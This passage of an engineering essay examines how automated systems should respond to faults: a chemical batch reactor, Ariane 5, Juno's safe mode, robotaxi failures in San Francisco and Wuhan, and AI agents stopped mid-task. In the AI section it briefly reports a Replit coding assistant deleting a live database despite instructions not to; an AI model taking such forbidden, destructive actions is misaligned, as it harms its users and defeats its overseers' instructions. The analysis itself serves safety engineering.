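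Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive that required a repair before the aircraft carried passengers again. The directive affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family in service. Most needed the previous version of the software, which took a few hours to load, and some needed new hardware. Airlines cancelled and delayed flights over a busy weekend but repaired nearly all the aircraft within days.

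The regulator could order this because a parked aircraft does not need its flight controls. The A320 fleet had a safe state on the ground, and using it mostly meant losing money and time. An A320 over an ocean when the directive came out had no safe state, and its crew had to rely on the suspect computers until they landed.

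## A chemical reactor and the Ariane 5 rocket: the wrong response to a fault

Airlines could ground the A320 safely because they could wait until each aircraft had landed. Automatic protection usually has to act within seconds of a fault, and its designers choose the response years in advance. A response that is safe most of the time may do harm if the fault comes at the wrong moment. This happened in a chemical reactor in England and on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. In both cases, computers responded to a fault as their designers had specified, and the response caused the accident.

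### The batch reactor

A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water in a batch reactor, which makes a chemical one load at a time. The catalyst sped up the reaction. The cooling water went to a reflux condenser, where it carried away heat as vapour from the hot liquid condensed and ran back into the vessel.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, publicized an accident at a computer-controlled chemical reactor. It happened at another company, according to an ICI safety newsletter published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The designers had programmed the computer to respond to any fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and stopped adjusting the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling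 water, so the flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) point out in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* that no component failure caused this accident. The computer followed its specification, and the relief valve opened to protect the vessel from excess pressure. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was the same kind of accident.

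The designers' rule makes sense for a plant that runs steadily. The valves are already in positions that keep the process stable, and leaving them there gives the operators time to investigate. But a batch reactor is steady for only part of each batch. Just after the catalyst goes in, the amount of cooling water the reactor needs changes from minute to minute.

A simplified calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how little time the operators might have. Suppose that warming the batch by 1 °C takes 20 megajoules. The reaction gives off 1 megawatt at first, and this doubles with every 10 °C. The low flow of water removes 0.2 megawatts. If T is the rise in temperature in degrees and t is the time in seconds, then

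dT/dt = (2^(T/10) − 0.2) / 20

Because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, a rise of 50 °C takes only about five minutes, compared with about 21 at the initial rate. Operators would have to discover within that time that the cooling was too low, and an alarm about a gearbox would give them no particular reason to check the cooling.

### Stopping, freezing and continuing

A designer can choose among three basic responses to a fault. *Stopping* means giving up the function and putting the outputs into a preset condition, such as power off or valves shut. *Freezing* means holding the outputs at their last values and ignoring new measurements. *Continuing* means still adjusting the outputs to new measurements, perhaps without the faulty part. The table shows each response applied to the reactor in the illustration.

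| Response to the gearbox warning | Before the catalyst goes in | Just after the catalyst goes in | Once the cooling matches the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: shut all valves, including the cooling water | Nothing happens | 50 °C hotter in 4.7 minutes | 50 °C hotter in 4.7 minutes |
| Freeze: leave all valves as they are | Nothing happens | 50 °C hotter in 5.2 minutes | Steady until something upsets the balance |
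| Continue: go on adjusting the valves | A reaction begins with a suspect gearbox | About 1 °C hotter if the cooling catches up within a minute | Steady |

No single response is best in every column. Before the catalyst goes in, stopping or freezing is safer than continuing, which starts a reaction that the plant may be unable to control. For example, if the gearbox drives the stirrer, mixing could stop halfway through the batch. Once the catalyst is in, the computer has to keep adjusting the cooling. Freezing is then only slightly better than stopping, because the valves stay where they are while the reaction speeds up.

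Continuing may also fail, if the reaction gives off more heat than the cooling can remove. The plant then has to stop the reaction, and switching off the controls is not enough to do that. *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Margetts, 1987) describes how. If something fails while the vessel is filling or emptying, the controller abandons its sequence and sets the valves to their safe positions. During the reaction, it alerts the operator when the temperature, pressure or level passes a limit. If the readings also pass the safe limits, the controller opens a valve in the bottom of the vessel to drain the batch into a tank of cold water, which quenches the reaction. It also opens the cooling valves and a vent, closes the inlets and checks that the level in the reactor is falling.

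This reactor has a safe state during the reaction, but it reaches that state only if the dump valve opens and the tank already contains cold water. Margetts suggests that operators could test the valve with every batch by emptying the finished product through it. The design also has a bursting disc, a plate that gives way at a set pressure, in case the trip fails.

Margetts therefore wants engineers to define a separate set of shutdown steps for each stage of the process. This complicates the controller, which must track the stage the process has reached, and gives engineers more software to check. Margetts warns that testing every combination of inputs and outputs at every step may be impossible. A single rule such as "leave everything as it is" is much easier to program and test, which may explain its appeal.

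### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and CNES, the French space agency, set up the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to the rocket's two guidance units.

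Each unit measured the rocket's attitude and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran as a backup with identical hardware and software. Both also ran an alignment function, which set up the measurements before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. The accident then developed as follows, with times counted from the ignition of the main engine:

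1. At −3 seconds, the guidance units switched to flight mode. The alignment function was due to run for another 50 seconds, including about 40 seconds of flight.
2. After lift-off, Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as its predecessor, Ariane 4. The alignment function calculated a number related to this velocity, which grew far beyond what the designers had expected.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the backup unit tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor.
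4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. It sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the pattern as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. At about 39 seconds, the air forces tore the boosters away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

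The alignment function would have switched off about ten seconds after the failure. It ran during flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If the launch team halted an Ariane 4 countdown in its last few seconds, the function kept the units aligned, so the team could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. A halted countdown is a safe state, and the feature shortened the delay from using it. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

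The designers had looked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to limit the processor load to 80% and believed that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, so nobody checked the velocity against the new rocket's flight.

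A realistic simulation would have exposed the problem. The project had planned to include the guidance electronics and software in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use a substitute model, partly because engineers considered the units already fully qualified.

### Why shutdown seemed reasonable

The specification required the unit to respond to any exception, an error that interrupts normal processing, by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the shutdown "finally proved fatal". Restarting in flight was not feasible because the unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's attitude.

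The board traced this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down is sensible for those failures, because a damaged processor may produce wrong numbers and a healthy backup can take over. Two units are very unlikely to suffer independent faults on the same flight.

But the oversized number came from the flight path, so it reached both units almost at once. The shutdown rule switched both off, though neither had a hardware fault. The three flight computers on the Airbus at Taipei shut themselves down in a similar way 24 years later.

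The harm done by the shutdown also depended on when it happened. Losing both units before ignition would have delayed the launch, but losing them in flight meant losing the rocket, so h, the chance that a stop does harm, rose from almost zero to almost one at lift-off. People on the ground still had some protection, because the rocket could destroy itself before it flew towards them, but its payload had no such safe state. The debris came down on mangrove swamp and savanna near the launch pad.

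Freezing a unit's output at its last attitude would not have helped for long, because the main computer would have steered by old data while the rocket kept turning. The best choice was for the units to drop the failed alignment calculation and keep measuring the rocket's attitude. This would have been easy, because the alignment no longer had any use.

The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It also recommended confining an exception to the task in which it occurs. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme accepted all the recommendations, and the corrections to the guidance units included "no processor shutdown" when a unit detected a fault.

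The board's third recommendation, that no sensor should ever be allowed to "stop sending best effort data", is more debatable. Qantas Flight 72 pitched nose-down because a faulty air-data unit kept sending data, and the aircraft would have been safer with only its two good units. The recommendation makes more sense for the last working unit than for the first unit to fail.

A rule that let a guidance unit shut down only while the other still worked might have saved Ariane 5. But the active unit would have had to detect the backup's failure within 50 milliseconds, less than one of the system's 72-millisecond data cycles. It would have been safer to keep sending the data, marked as doubtful, so that the main computer could use them if no better data were available.

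### Safe mode on the way to Jupiter

Most spacecraft have a *safe mode*, in which they stop some functions and continue others. *Juno spacecraft resumes full flight* (2013) describes how the computer may start this mode when conditions on board are not as expected. NASA's Juno spacecraft entered safe mode in October 2013, soon after flying past Earth on its way to Jupiter. Its computer turned off the instruments and a few non-critical components and pointed the spacecraft at the Sun to power the solar arrays.

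Safe mode suits a cruise between planets, when a spacecraft coasts without using its engine and has nothing nearby to hit. The spacecraft must still control its direction, keep its batteries charged and receive commands, so safe mode also depends on continuous control. But it needs little equipment, and engineers on Earth have time to find the fault. Scientific American reports that Juno's operators typically restored normal operations within hours to days.

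They would not have had that time when Juno arrived at Jupiter in July 2016. The spacecraft had to fire its main engine for about 35 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If the engine had stopped too early, Juno would have flown past and been unable to try again. Radio signals took about 48 minutes to reach Earth, so the burn was over before controllers could learn that it had begun. Mission designers therefore commonly suppress safe mode during such burns and have the computer try to finish them despite a fault.

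Juno's next planned burn, during a close pass on 19 October 2016, would have shortened its orbit from about 53 days to 14. Several days before the pass, managers postponed the burn because two helium valves had not responded as expected. A little over 13 hours before the closest approach, Juno entered safe mode for what seemed to be an unrelated reason. *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby*, from JPL, which manages the mission, describes the spacecraft as healthy and gives 11 December as the next close pass. The scientists lost observations because the instruments were off, but Juno was already in an orbit it could stay in and would come round again, whereas missing the July burn would have ended the mission at Jupiter.

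### How often the fault comes at the wrong moment

The accident-rate formula used one value of h for the whole system. If stopping is more dangerous in some phases than in others, the right value is an average:

h = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …

Here q₁ is the share of stops that happen in the first phase, h₁ is the chance that a stop in that phase does harm, and so on. The same formula works for freezing.

Suppose that freezing the reactor's controls is disastrous during ten minutes of a ten-hour batch and harmless otherwise. If gearbox warnings come at random times, an average of one in 60 will fall within those ten minutes, so h is about 0.017. Someone who tested the response at a random moment would probably find nothing wrong. The plant could also have dozens of warnings before the first accident, and its operators might take this as evidence that the rule was safe.

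However, faults do not always occur at random. On Ariane 5, the conversion failed because the rocket was flying fast, so this fault could happen only when a shutdown would be disastrous. Its q for the flight phase was 1, regardless of how many hours the units had run safely on the ground. Juno had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when it entered safe mode twice around one close pass. Close passes are when its instruments have the most to observe. *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, from JPL, reports early indications that both events occurred in Jupiter's radiation belts. A designer who considers only how much of the time a stop would be dangerous can badly underestimate h, because the conditions that make a stop dangerous may also cause the fault.

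### Were these only specification errors?

A software engineer could object that safe states have little to do with either accident, because the computers followed bad specifications and better ones would have prevented the damage. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the guidance software. Leveson and Stephanopoulos likewise attribute the reactor accident to how the reactor's parts interacted. An engineer could have prevented the Ariane accident by protecting one more conversion, and the reactor accident by telling the computer to ignore the gearbox, without thinking about safe states.

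The specifications were wrong, but fixing only the fault that triggered each accident would have left the dangerous response in place. Protecting the horizontal velocity variable would have left two others in the guidance units unprotected, and an error in either could still have shut both units down in flight. The board made the same distinction when it wrote that the conversion error "in itself did not cause the mission to fail". At the reactor, a warning from some other machine could have held the cooling water at a constant flow, just as the gearbox warning did.

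In both cases the designers assumed that one response led to a safe state, and did not check that this state existed in every phase. The reactor's designers needed to ask what would happen if the controls froze just after the catalyst went in, and Ariane 5's designers needed to ask what would steer the rocket if both units shut down in flight. They could have asked both questions without foreseeing low gearbox oil or an oversized number. This is the main advantage of checking the response separately from the faults, because designers can list the phases of a flight or a batch more easily than everything that might go wrong in them.

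The check can still fail if the software misidentifies the phase. Ariane's alignment function calculated as if the rocket were standing still on its launch pad, so in flight it processed the rocket's movement as sensor errors.

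## Driverless cars: when stopping is safe in one place and dangerous in another

A car parked at the kerb needs no computer to stay safe. If the same car stops in the middle lane of a motorway, another vehicle may hit it, and if it stops across a narrow street, it may block an ambulance. In the batch reactor and on Ariane 5, the danger of stopping depended on the phase of the work. For a car, it depends mostly on the place, who is nearby and how many other cars have stopped. A driverless car has a safe state, but it often has to keep driving for a while to reach it.

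### What replaces the driver

*Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, by Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch, explains that most electronic systems in ordinary cars can switch themselves off when they fail because a person can take over immediately. Whether this remains true depends on the level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering society, defines from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2 the driver watches the road all the time. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks, so the automation has to keep working until they do. At Levels 4 and 5 the car cannot rely on anyone inside to take over. Level 4 cars, which include today's robotaxis, drive themselves only in certain areas or conditions.

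Under J3016, a Level 4 car that cannot or should not finish its trip is expected to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and J3016 is not presented as a safety standard.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not pause. Such a car still depends on a remote person as its fallback.

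### Three ways to stop

A driverless car with a fault can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive on to a safer place. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, published a scheme that chose among these options according to how much of the car still worked. With a tolerable fault, the car finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. With a more serious one, it pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If it had lost the main system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane, which was the most exposed place to stop but required the least of the car's remaining abilities.

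The table adds illustrative times, and it assumes that the backup equipment fails once in 10,000 hours.

| Response | What must still work | Time needed | Chance that the backup fails on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, enough steering to stay in the lane, and power for both | 5 seconds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pull over to the kerb | The same, plus the motor, a view of the sides and rear, and a way to find a free space | 30 seconds | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
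| Drive to the depot | Everything needed for normal driving, perhaps at lower speed | 20 minutes | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The car as a whole can be fail-safe only if some of its parts are fail-operational for these seconds or minutes. This is much easier than in an aircraft because the backup is needed for less time. The same backup would fail on about one in 1,000 ten-hour flights, which is 1,200 times as often as during a 30-second move to the kerb.

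This advantage disappears if the backup has already failed when the car needs it. If the only check on the backup is a test after every 24 hours of driving, it will be broken 0.12% of the time on average, which is over 1,400 times the chance that it fails while the car is pulling over. The car therefore has to check its backup continuously, as Cruise said its cars did for their critical systems. The main system and the backup also need separate power supplies, or one electrical fault will disable both.

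Heinrich and colleagues simulated two control units that each ran two copies of the software. Over 12 months, the system had only about an 86% chance of avoiding complete failure, partly because the software could crash and restart. But it spent 99.7% of the time with enough redundancy to check itself or to reach a safe condition. The car has to stay parked for the other 0.3%, about 26 hours a year.

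By this arithmetic, pulling over is nearly always better than stopping in the lane. It adds a risk of about seven in ten million that the backup fails on the way, so it is worth doing if it prevents even one accident in a million stops. But the arithmetic covers only equipment failures, and a car whose equipment all works can still misjudge its surroundings.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco, threw her into the path of an empty driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what the Cruise car did next, and Cruise published Exponent's findings. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

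1. At 0 seconds the car had just begun to brake and was travelling at 18.6 mph. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could see little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car.
2. At 0.23 seconds the left front wheel ran over her.
3. At 1.78 seconds the car stopped.
4. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again. The programmed response to this kind of side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.
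5. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
6. At 5.8 seconds it detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. It treated this as a malfunction and began to stop.
7. At 8.8 seconds it came to rest with her still underneath.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. If the software had recognised a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The software needed to locate the woman but did not need to recognise her as a person, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle or a large object as a vulnerable road user.

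The car stopped because a check on its wheels indicated a fault in the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The diagnosis was wrong, since the pedestrian's body was holding the wheel back, but stopping was still the right response.

Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman concludes more generally that after a collision, a car should establish where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it, before it moves, and that a short wait for remote help is worth the disruption to traffic. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. When firefighters arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the woman.

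San Franciscans had complained loudly about Cruise cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have influenced the design, since they would have given the company a reason to get its cars out of the way quickly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to a Cruise statement, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had not told it about the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

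### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when its cars stood still for too long. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

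Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. At a later city hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said the cars had performed fairly well at first. As the evening went on, more of them sent requests for checks, which overloaded the system.

A queue of this kind can grow suddenly. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, each of whom answers one request a minute. If each car drives for an hour between requests, the staff can keep up, and only about 13 cars are stopped at any time. If each car drives for only ten minutes between requests, the staff can still release only 20 cars a minute, so no more than 200 can be moving at once and at least 600 are stopped. A sixfold increase in how often moving cars need help has raised the number of stopped cars more than 40 times.

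Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith had thought the cause might be poor handling of the queue, a lost wireless connection, or cars rejecting the advice they received. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in the order they arrived might release a car that had nowhere to go.

State regulators count a stop as a "stoppage event" if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo told them its fleet had 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them, and people had to retrieve the rest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area, so there were nearly two stoppages per car.

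The agency describes what some of the stops did:

- Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that more units could get through.
- A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The city had already sent the company a message to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.
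- Seven reports mentioned blocked public transport vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times while the city's 911 operators had about 40% more calls than usual. One hotline call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The surge in requests that stopped the cars had also overwhelmed the people who could have moved them, which made this a common-cause failure of the cars and their backup.

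Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's own records list only three. The city thinks it undercounted because its staff were busy, and it concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

Most of these stops would have been harmless on an ordinary day, because emergency vehicles can usually drive around one stalled car or take another street. Suppose an ambulance can choose among three separate routes of ten blocks each. If one block in 1,000 is impassable, each route has about a 1% chance of being blocked, and all three are blocked on about one trip in a million. If one block in 20 is impassable, each route has about a 40% chance of being blocked, and all three are blocked on about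 6% of trips. Making impassable blocks 50 times as common thus makes failed trips about 65,000 times as common. The harm done by a stop, h in the accident-rate formula, therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service only prevented new trips. The cars already on the road still had to drive past the same dark signals to reach a parking place or a depot, so the fleet could reach its safe state only if its cars kept driving reliably.

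### Wuhan

More passengers were caught in stopped cars on 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

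Passengers waited for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The doors opened, but a police officer quoted by GDN Online said some people hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Like passengers on a stranded train, they could stay in a stopped vehicle or walk where others were moving. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

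The trouble in San Francisco began outside the cars, when traffic lights went dark. In Wuhan, police pointed to the robotaxi system itself, and investigators were still looking for the cause the next day. Cars that share software and remote services can all fail at once, just as identical flight computers can. An airline can reduce this risk by flying different types of aircraft, but a robotaxi company usually runs the same software on all its cars.

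### What regulators and companies changed

Waymo said within days that it would give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and revise its emergency procedures. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised. It also agreed with city officials that it relied too much on firefighters and police to move its disabled cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the supervisors, San Francisco's elected legislators, doubted that the promised changes were enough.

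California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records that the parts on emergencies came into force on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also send an electronic message declaring an area closed. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, and that the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that breaks the rules. Companies must tell emergency crews how to remove a car from the road, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes.

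These rules would have helped the dispatcher who waited on hold about the car near Grant Avenue. They do less about the queue, because a company can send the order within two minutes while the car is still waiting for permission to cross a junction. San Francisco had wanted to address the cause more directly by having companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and rehearse them with the city.

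Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities stopped issuing new Level 4 licences to Baidu and its competitors, and told local governments to review safety more strictly.

### Should a car stop when in doubt?

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. This default makes sense because stopping needs less working equipment than any other response, and a car that has misunderstood its surroundings cannot judge well whether moving is safe. The Cruise car injured the pedestrian further because it moved when it should have waited. Waymo's more decisive cars may also make mistakes that a remote worker would have prevented. The number of such mistakes depends on how often the worker would have told the car to wait, which cannot be determined from the 7,000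 successful crossings.

The argument against stopping in traffic for a remote check is that the stop can endanger people outside the car. Suppose the check prevents one accident in 100,000 requests. If one stop in a million does harm, the check prevents ten times as much harm as it causes. If so many cars are waiting that one stop in 10,000 does harm, the check causes ten times as much harm as it prevents. An earthquake could be worse than a blackout, since it can start fires, block roads and cut communications at the same time. Koopman said in a report carried by LexisNexis that after a failure like this one, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

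Koopman's criticism of Waymo when its cars waited is compatible with his view that the Cruise car should have waited. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. On this view, each car can keep stopping when in doubt as long as the company ensures that only a few do so at once, for example by taking cars off the road early in a blackout or keeping more remote staff in reserve. Heinrich and colleagues recommend reducing the need for such staff by having cars sort their own faults by severity, as spacecraft do, and refer only the worst to a person.

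The two events also call for different defaults. After a collision, the car should stay where it is, because somebody may be under it, moving can do irreversible harm, and a remote worker needs only a few seconds to look. At a dark junction, the car knows roughly what is around it and may have to wait many minutes, so it would do better to clear the junction and wait at the kerb, which is close to the minimum that Smith wants. But the car then has to drive safely for another half a minute while unsure of its situation, and a backup computer does not help if it misjudges the scene in the same way.

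## AI agents: what happens when one is stopped in the middle of a task

An AI agent stopped in the middle of a task can leave the job half done while people and other programs go on using the result. The harm therefore depends mainly on what the agent was changing when it stopped, whereas a stopped car is dangerous because of where it stands.

### Four kinds of work

In an AI agent, the model only produces text. Some of that text is a request for an action, such as reading a file or sending a payment. Ordinary software called the *harness* carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. An agent stops when its harness stops carrying out requests.

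| Kind of work | What a stop leaves behind | What must still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | An unfinished answer | Nothing |
| Editing files in an isolated copy | A copy that someone can delete | Nothing |
| Acting on outside systems, such as payments, messages and live databases | Every change made so far, possibly inconsistent | Whatever completes or reverses the changes |
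| Controlling a process continuously | A process that nothing is adjusting | Another controller |

For the first two kinds, the chance that a stop does harm, h, is close to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect.

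This works only if the copy is really separate from the original. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Stopping the assistant could have prevented the damage only if it was done before the deletion.

Doing nothing can also be the wrong response. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that looks after electric vehicles and can order a vehicle to use less power if its battery is overheating. If any check on the agent's proposal fails, a supervising program triggers a "safe halt". The program sends no command, explains the problem and alerts a person. This is safe if the overheating warning was false or the vehicle protects its own battery. Otherwise the battery stays hot until the person responds, much as the batch reactor's cooling water stayed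 too low after the gearbox warning.

### Moving customer records

Suppose a shop uses an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one in 40 steps.

1. In steps 1 to 20, the agent copies the records and checks the copies. The shop's programs still use the old database.
2. In steps 21 to 26, it switches the programs to the new database one after another, starting with ordering, then billing. Until the last one has moved, some programs write to one database while others read from the other.
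3. In steps 27 to 40, it tidies up. At step 30 it emails customers a link to their new account page, and at step 40 it deletes the old database.

A stop during the copying leaves an unused copy, and a stop during the tidying leaves a new database that already works. But after a stop in steps 21 to 26, a customer may place an order that never reaches the billing program. If the steps take equal time and stops come at random, a blind stop falls in one of those six steps 6 times in 40, so h is 15%.

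The true figure could be much higher. If each of those six steps takes five minutes and each of the others takes one, the switch takes up 30 of the 64 minutes, and h rises to 47%. Faults may also be more likely during the switch, because changing live programs can go wrong in more ways than copying.

The shop could respond to an alarm by stopping the agent at once or by freezing it, as the reactor's designers froze their controls. *Freezing* an agent means pausing it with its memory intact so it can resume later. However, customers' orders keep arriving while the programs use different databases.

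Resuming a stopped agent is also difficult, because its state includes its plans and what it has inferred about the task, as well as its data. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether a checkpoint should save all the text in the model's context, a summary or an explicit plan.

*Rollback* means undoing completed steps to return to an earlier consistent state. Here, software prepared in advance would switch every program back to the old database and copy back the orders that arrived in the meantime. The shop could instead let the agent finish the switch and stop at the end of step 26, when the data are next consistent.

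The table compares these responses when an alarm comes at a random step. It assumes rollback works 99 times in 100. It also assumes the shop uses rollback or finishing only during the switch and otherwise stops the agent at once. The last column assumes the alarm was right and each further step has a 10% chance of damaging the data.

| Response | Bad endings if the agent is sound | Bad endings if the agent is faulty |
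|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 15% | 15% |
| Freeze | 15%, until someone intervenes | 15%, until someone intervenes |
| Roll back | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Finish the switch, then stop | 0% | 4.5% |

Finishing looks better than stopping in both columns only because the table counts all bad endings as equal. A faulty agent that continues from a random point in the switch does damage about 30% of the time. Stopping at once is better if that damage would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as a half-finished switch. Finishing is therefore suitable for a false alarm or a minor fault, but not when the agent may be deleting records.

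The shop can avoid this choice by having ordinary software make the switch instead of the agent. The harness could offer the switch as a single operation. The agent would request it, and the software would either complete all six steps or reverse them. Databases already do this internally with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. One transaction can rarely cover a database, a bank and an email service, so someone has to write the recovery steps for work that involves all three.

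Writing those steps in advance is harder for an agent than for the batch reactor, whose controller followed a fixed sequence. Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied their order. They point out that a varying order complicates rollback even when the result is correct. An engineer cannot mark steps 21 to 26 as dangerous if the agent may do the same work in steps 9, 17 and 33.

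### What rollback cannot undo

After step 30 of the record move, customers have an email with a link to the new account page. Rolling back would break the link and could not undo what customers have already read. From then on, the shop should normally repair any fault and finish the job. After step 40, it can return to the old database only if it has a backup that the agent could not delete.

Other actions have the same problem. A refund can return a payment, but it does not reverse a missed rent payment or a bank charge that followed. A company can correct a published message, but people may already have acted on it, and no correction can make anyone forget leaked personal data. Nowaczyk calls a later step that makes up for an earlier one a *compensating action*. This step can itself fail, and it may repair only part of the harm.

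A stop can also leave doubt about whether an action happened. Suppose the harness sends a payment and stops before recording it. When the agent resumes, its records show no payment, so it may pay again. Nowaczyk recommends giving each request an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. The key prevents a second payment but does not reverse the first.

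The order of the work therefore matters. The shop could send its email after the final checks and have a person approve the deletion. Nowaczyk's vehicle agent may issue only reversible commands with fixed limits, which keeps its mistakes small even if nobody notices them immediately.

### Failures that look like work

These responses help only if the fault is detected. A crashed agent is easy to detect because its requests stop, but a faulty agent may keep making requests that look normal.

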